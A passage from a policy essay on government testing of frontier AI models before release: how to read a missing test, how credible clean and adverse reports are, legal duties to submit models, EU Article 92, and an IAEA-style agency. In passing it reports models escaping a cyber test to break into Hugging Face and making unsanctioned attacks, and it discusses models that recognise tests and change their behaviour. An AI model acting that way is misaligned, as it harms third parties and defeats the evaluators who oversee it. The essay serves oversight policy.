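The cost of revealing a score has a similar effect. If that cost is equivalent to 10 points, sellers with scores below 20 stay silent even though everyone knows they have a score.

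People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of this game. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts for senders who expect withholding to work. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies seldom get that feedback, because they rarely find out what a missing test would have shown.

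### When a developer doesn't submit a model

A developer that skips a government test has still tested the model itself, so like an apple seller who says nothing about the quality of his apples, it probably knows more about the flaws than anyone else. A government that hears nothing might conclude that the developer is hiding something.

But few of the conditions behind that conclusion hold. Outsiders can't notice that a developer is silent about a model they have never heard of, such as one a company uses only internally. Submitting a model takes staff time and may expose trade secrets or delay a release. The developer may also have had no real choice. The UK institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and the White House was later reported to have asked developers to let US testers go first.

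Smith notes that Dye's model also covers a manager who has information but can't credibly convey it. A developer whose government has asked it to keep an AI model from British testers is in much the same position, because it can't use the UK institute to confirm its results, even if they are excellent.

More invented numbers show how much the innocent reasons matter. Keep the 20% chance of a serious flaw, and suppose that a developer with a flawed model avoids testing half the time because of the flaw. Suppose also that 2% of all models miss the test for unrelated reasons. Then 51% of flawed models and 2% of sound ones go untested, and the chance that an untested model is flawed is

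(0.20 × 0.51) ÷ (0.20 × 0.51 + 0.80 × 0.02) ≈ 86%.

If unrelated reasons keep 40% of models out of testing instead, 70% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones go untested, and the chance that an untested model is flawed is only about 30%. The missing test is still weak evidence of a flaw, but it would be unfair to treat it as an admission of one.

A government that tells its companies to stay away from a foreign institute therefore gives any company with something to hide an excuse to refuse testing. If the White House has dropped its objection, as Butcher reported, an American developer that withholds a model from the UK institute no longer has that excuse. British officials should then infer more from a refusal in December than from the one in September.

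The developer can easily say "our government asked us not to," but outsiders can check this only if the government confirms it. The unnamed US official's account in Politico helps Anthropic's reputation a little, though other governments still don't know whether the request was the reason for this particular decision.

### Adverse findings and clean ones

A report is good evidence if the institute would have been much less likely to publish it had it been false. A government that wants its own companies to do well has a motive to publish a clean result whether or not it is true, but very little motive to invent a flaw in their products. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe its adverse findings about those companies than its clean results.

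By the earlier calculation, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw to 7.3% for a reader who fully trusts the institute. For a reader who thinks officials would turn half of all adverse findings into clean reports, it lowers the chance only to 14.3%. An adverse report puts the chance at about 78% for both readers, unless they suspect the institute of inventing adverse findings.

AISI's report on the unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is credible because publishing it could have hurt the institute. OpenAI isn't a British company, but AISI depends on it for early access to the next model, and the report could have put that access at risk. The institute's account of its own failed cyber test in July is even more credible, because it embarrassed the institute itself.

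A reader has to know where the government's interest lies before trusting a report more for this reason. For example, the US government is in a dispute with Anthropic, so an American finding against that company would deserve less extra trust than the same finding about a company on good terms with the White House.

Evidence of a dangerous capability can also help a developer. A report that Mythos Preview can take over a simulated company network may worry regulators, but it also shows customers and investors that Anthropic has built a very capable model. Reports of a weak protection or an unsanctioned attack are better examples of findings against the developer's interest, because they are much harder to use as advertising.

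An institute can gain in the long run from publishing bad news. Smith observes that managers often disclose bad news even though the simple theory predicts they would hide it, and suggests that a reputation for openness may be one reason. If an institute regularly reports flaws, readers can assume it publishes more of what it finds, so its silence about other models becomes more reassuring. The US centre can't build that reputation while its reports on American models stay private, however good its tests are.

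### Why a rival may suspect favouritism

A Chinese official could reasonably doubt the US centre's results because the centre's stated purposes include defending American companies abroad. In a February 2026 press release about measurement, NIST wrote that the centre's work in the international network was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests". Other governments' institutes presumably have national interests too, but few would state them so openly.

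The centre's choice of what to publish adds to the suspicion. After officials had reportedly halted its reviews, it still released an assessment, made jointly with the UK institute, that compared China's Kimi K3 with American models. A Chinese laboratory can check the Kimi K3 results because Moonshot has published the model's weights. The American results are harder to check, since the best American models are closed and the laboratory may not have the same hacking tasks.

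British involvement makes the results a little more credible to outsiders. The UK institute has its own staff and methods, and it has published unflattering results about American models. It also found that open-weight models such as China's DeepSeek V4-Pro were catching up, which a defender of American companies would not want to advertise. But a Chinese reader could point out that Britain is an American ally and gets most of its frontier models from American companies.

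An outside inspector would ease the problem, as OSART does for nuclear plants by barring reviewers from the host country. The Canadian post on what evaluators should share recommends that they disclose their relationship with the developer. A useful disclosure from a government institute would also cover its duties towards the developer's industry and who can stop it from publishing.

Some people in countries friendly to the United States are suspicious of it, as its rivals are. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a closed meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where experts and policymakers feared that the US was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Because of the meeting's rules, the article doesn't name the speakers, who weren't discussing a particular test result. If people in friendly countries have such doubts, an American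 report that finds no problems with a model is unlikely to persuade many people in Beijing.

American officials would probably be just as sceptical of a clean Chinese report. In 2024 they would also have had trouble finding a Chinese institute to exchange results with. Araujo and colleagues described a Chinese AI Safety Network of several organisations, but it had little apparent government involvement and little published information about its work.

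Adverse findings are easier for rivals to believe, but governments have good reason to withhold the details of some of them. Thurnherr warns that leaked evaluation results could point a competing state towards research it hadn't thought promising. A detailed American report that a new model had found a much better way to attack power grids would probably convince Chinese officials that the danger was real, but it might also lead them to build a similar model.

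## Whether legal duties and shared testing would give stronger assurance

A foreign official who sees no test result for a new American model must consider several explanations, including that the developer refused the test. A law requiring developers to submit their models would rule out refusal for the models it covered. Britain debated whether to pass such a law for much of 2026, and the European Union already has a law that comes close.

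### The case for voluntary testing

The British government's fullest defence of the voluntary system came from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whose evidence to MPs on 8 July appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). As far as Narayan knew, no country outside the United States had obtained unreleased models by passing a law. Britain had obtained them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI without one, which Narayan attributed to the skill of its testers. The minister did not rule out a law, but wanted to judge it by whether it would give Britain better access.

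The 2025 work on model protections supports this argument. OpenAI let British testers read its monitors' reasoning, and Anthropic gave them a list of known weaknesses. It would be hard to obtain as much by law. A company under a legal duty will probably hand over little beyond what the law requires, and the law's drafters can't know which prototype the testers will need.

Other defenders worry about delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley" (quoted in Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*).

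Narayan, the minister, told the committee that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from the three companies, but admitted that Britain's access was "very tenuous". His evidence was out of date eight weeks later, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, also pointed to gaps in the tests that did take place. The institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a shortened schedule left it with only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models.

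The argument from candour is also weak, because compulsory oversight doesn't rule out voluntary review. Nuclear plants have national regulators with legal powers and still let WANO's reviewers in. A developer could likewise submit a model for a compulsory test and invite the same testers back for franker work, though it would probably want them to promise not to tell a regulator what they learned.

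### The case for a legal duty

The committee that questioned Narayan, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took the opposite view in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In a speech on 5 December, covered in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, said that independent evaluation should become an established requirement for advanced AI, and compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. In the United States, support for vetting models extends to some conservative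 campaigners, including the Alliance for a Better Future.

One good argument for mandatory testing is that the voluntary system can put companies at a disadvantage for cooperating. In September the UK institute published an unflattering report on OpenAI's Astra because OpenAI had submitted the model for testing, but it published none on Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had not submitted that model. If every developer had to submit its models, none could gain by withholding them.

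A fixed trigger would also show outsiders which tests to expect, but it is hard to write. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a law would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, including its tools, passwords and network access. The distinction matters because a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has a company's login details.

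A legal duty to submit models for testing is meant to stop developers from opting out, but a developer can still withdraw from the market. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law on models sold in Britain would not have covered it. A broader law would have forced Anthropic to choose between obeying a British statute and following a White House request. It would probably have followed the request, since the US government had recently shown that it could take Anthropic's products offline.

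A power to access models also does little by itself. Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain couldn't stop a dangerous model from being released. Narayan agreed, adding that it couldn't stop capable Chinese models either. The committee treats the lack of a power to halt releases as a separate gap. Funding is another limit. Metreweli compared the UK institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, or about £1 for every £25,000. A duty to submit every frontier model might give the institute more models than it could test properly.

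Law can also protect developers. Carvao argues that testing before release becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, appeal rights and protection from political interference. Anthropic had few of these protections in June 2026, when the Commerce Department gave it about 90 minutes to comply with an order on Fable 5. A company that expects its government to intervene may be better off under a statute than facing informal demands.

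### The British government's position

The British government has changed its position several times. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any developer that refused. In June 2025 an MP asked about mandatory testing before release, and the minister Feryal Clark replied the next month that the government would introduce AI legislation (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By April 2026 the government's position was that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

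The agent incidents of July 2026 revived the question. Besides the UK institute's own accident, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A duty to submit models before release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. Controls on what companies do with models internally and a duty to report incidents would have been more relevant, and the business committee asked for both.

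In October the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026), the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith opposed the clause and complained that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. The business committee still listed access to models as a gap in its report of 18 November, so either the power was not yet law or the committee thought it inadequate.

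On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, Business Quarter reported. He argued that Britain might lose access to models developed overseas if it legislated alone. His position is only just compatible with the October clause. As Smith describes the clause, it would bring a developer within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. It would therefore apply to models that important British organisations already rely on, whereas Reynolds was rejecting a test that every frontier model would have to take before release.

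Smith cites some evidence on lost access. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain reached 7% without any law on frontier testing, so other causes must account for at least part of the delay. If a British duty raised the figure to the European level, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That would be a real loss, especially if one of the four were the best available tool for finding software flaws, but a much smaller one than a general loss of access.

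### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, a power that British ministers have hesitated to take. The Commission can use it to check whether the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate serious risks, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

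Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks after the computing used to train a model passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or after they learn that it will. This resembles a nuclear declaration more closely than anything in the British or American arrangements does, because a developer that fails to declare such a model breaks the law.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, so it had held them for only four months by early December. The Act allows the Commission to hold talks with a developer before formally asking for access, and requires it to protect confidential information. Outsiders could therefore be unaware of a first use of the power for some time.

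The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The power to demand access is therefore better suited to released models, and it will mostly not cover models that a company uses only internally. Narayan's remark that no statute had secured access before release could stay true even if the Commission used its power often.

### Proposals for the American framework

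The Federation of American Scientists would keep the American framework voluntary and add outside checks on the government's judgment. Its proposed assessors include MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which run federally funded research centres. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for a "trusted partner", based on what each partner does.

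Published criteria would be easy to produce and would help allies immediately. British officials could check whether their institute qualified for early access, which they couldn't do in September. The assessors would be less helpful to a foreign reader because the Defense Department would designate them, so a Chinese official would see one part of the American government checking another. One of the department's senior officials was also calling Anthropic a supply chain risk in September.

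### Why a national law may not convince a rival

A legal duty mainly changes whether a model reaches the testers. For a rival to hear about a serious flaw, the testers must also catch it and their government must publish it:

chance of hearing = share of models submitted × share of flaws caught × share of findings published.

When a government publishes little of what its tests find, forcing companies to submit more models mostly informs that government. Suppose developers submit half their models, tests catch 70% of serious flaws and the government publishes 10% of its findings. The rival then learns of about 3.5% of the flaws. A law requiring developers to submit every model would raise this to 7%. If submission stayed voluntary but the government published 80% of its findings, the figure would be 28%, and with both changes it would be 56%. The numbers are invented, but the order of the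 results doesn't depend much on them.

Compulsory testing could make a rival country more nervous. The director of the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and the agency might also want to use a model's hacking skills against China. A compulsory test would assure the US government that no American company was hiding such a model, but China would also know that an American spy agency had early access to all of them.

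A country can likewise have strict nuclear laws and still want the bomb, which is why nuclear safeguards don't rely on its own regulator.

### Five changes aimed at a rival

Several possible reforms would give outsiders more to rely on than the testing government's word. The table shows how each would perform on the six questions used earlier to compare AI testing with nuclear practice.

| Change | Question it changes | What it leaves unverified | Security cost |
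|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners from several countries | Who chooses the examiners, and to some extent who sees the result | Models nobody submitted; whether the released model matches the tested one | More governments learn what the model can do and how to get past its protections |
| A secure shared facility | Who sets the scope, because the testers control the machines | Whether the copy brought in is the one on sale | Another copy of the weights, in a place spies would target |
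| Cryptographic identifiers | What declaration is checked | Whether the model is safe; models with no identifier | Very low for the identifier; higher if servers must prove what they run |
| Publication by default | Who sees the result | Whether the test was thorough and the report honest | Details may help attackers |
| A voluntary-offer list | Who starts the examination | Models left off the list | The list reveals what companies have, and outsiders get access to models they select |

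None of the five affects what happens after a bad result, so a rival could learn much more and still be unable to stop a release.

The one proven benefit of mixed teams is that they catch mistakes. When three institutes tested the same open model in 2024, comparing their work exposed a scoring error that one team might have missed alone. Whether a mixed team reassures a rival depends on who is on it. British, Canadian and Japanese examiners would do little to reassure Beijing, and many American officials would refuse to give Chinese examiners access to an unreleased model. Both sides might accept examiners from a country they deal with comfortably, perhaps Singapore. The United States could have the right to reject individual examiners, as states can with IAEA inspectors.

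A shared facility could keep the examiners' questions from developers and stop examiners from leaving with the weights, but it would need extraordinary security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and notes that no AI company then met even the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top level is meant to stop a capable state, and employees of several states would work inside this facility. Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of six kinds of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure, but only for private evaluators. Someone would have to redo that work for examiners who report to foreign governments.

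The identifiers would use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If a developer changes a single weight, the string changes completely, and with a sound function nobody can practically make a different file with the same string. The examiners would record the string for the model they tested, and the developer would publish the string for the model it released, so anyone could compare the two.

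For a model with published weights, this works today. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't see the file, so the developer's server would have to prove which file it was running, probably with special hardware. Filters and system prompts would need their own identifiers. Harmless updates would also break the match, so a developer that compressed a model to run it more cheaply would have to explain why the identifiers differed. The scheme would also need cryptography that stays secure. Business Quarter noted that in December 2026, amid warnings about weaknesses in established systems, OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their moves to more secure standards.

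Test reports could be published by default under a 90-day rule like the one for OSART reports, with technical details of attacks removed. The most useful part might be a public register of which models each institute had requested, which it had received and why any were missing. British MPs asked for part of this information in 2024. Such a register would have settled much of the speculation about Mythos 5.1 without revealing anything about the model.

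With a voluntary-offer list, a government would list eligible models and outsiders would pick some to test, as the IAEA does with facilities in the nuclear-weapon states. Suppose a list has ten models, including three that the developers would rather nobody examined, and outsiders pick three at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the awkward ones is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 71%.

That is a decent deterrent and requires little testing, but a developer could persuade its government to leave the three models off the list.

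### An IAEA for AI

Nuclear inspectors look for undeclared plants partly by tracking ore and equipment. Belfield proposes tracking computer chips in a similar way, under an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI.

Belfield would build the agency gradually. National institutes would first test models and set up data sharing, and international summits would turn their common practices into standards. The agency would then compare what companies publish with independent findings, and eventually try out audits of data centres. A separate agreement would deny the most advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that lost its certification couldn't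 rely on a stockpile for long.

Belfield argues that AI training gives inspectors something physical to check because it needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, while accepting critics' point that a finished model is intangible software. By 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

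Inspectors could therefore count chip-hours. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, a run at that threshold needs about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If auditors can account for these to within 5%, up to 44 million could be missing, which isn't enough for a secret run. In a data centre with a million chips, the same 5% is 438 million chip-hours, enough for six secret runs. Large plutonium plants have the same problem, since a small percentage error in their accounts can hide enough material for a bomb.

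Remote checks might reduce the error. Belfield describes sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips and seeing whether they respond in time. A chip busy with an undeclared job would respond late, and the auditor would learn nothing about the job's content.

Belfield's reply does not answer the harder form of the objection. Eight kilograms of plutonium is inherently dangerous, whereas a count of chip-hours shows only how large a training run could have been. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in how accurately they can answer questions about viruses and in how well their protections work. The UK institute also found that an old model can do much more with more computing power at the time of use. Unlike plutonium, published weights can be copied, and anyone can run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them.

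Chip accounting could thus help show that a list of models was complete, which no current test does, but testers would still have to establish whether the models on it were safe. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that more disclosure is no longer enough once a model can recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour, even if overseers have full access to its weights. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since the institutes still find plenty of bad behaviour in models that suspect a test. But neither a legal right of access nor an international inspectorate would by itself solve the problem of models that recognise tests.

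Events since 2024 have mostly gone against Belfield's timetable. Belfield built on an American requirement to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also expected institutes to share the results of the next round of tests with their partners and probably the public. Instead, the institutes' network has concentrated on methods, and the US centre has largely stopped publishing. These setbacks needn't be permanent. The IAEA's safeguards were also limited at first, covering only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after its founding.

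A more serious weakness is that the agency might not include China. Belfield thinks it would most likely consist of American allies, because of espionage fears and Chinese anger at chip controls. Such an agency could reassure Germany about American companies, but China would have no inspectors and no access to the findings. China would have to rely on what it could observe for itself, as the superpowers relied on satellites when the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. Satellites can find a 5-gigawatt data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

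Britain wants to start with the G20, a group of major economies that includes both China and the United States. It takes over the presidency in 2027 and hopes to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister suggested that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". Experts who worked inside a company every day might notice a powerful model that the company had never submitted for testing. How much they would reassure China about an American lab would depend on who appointed them and whether they could tell China what they saw.
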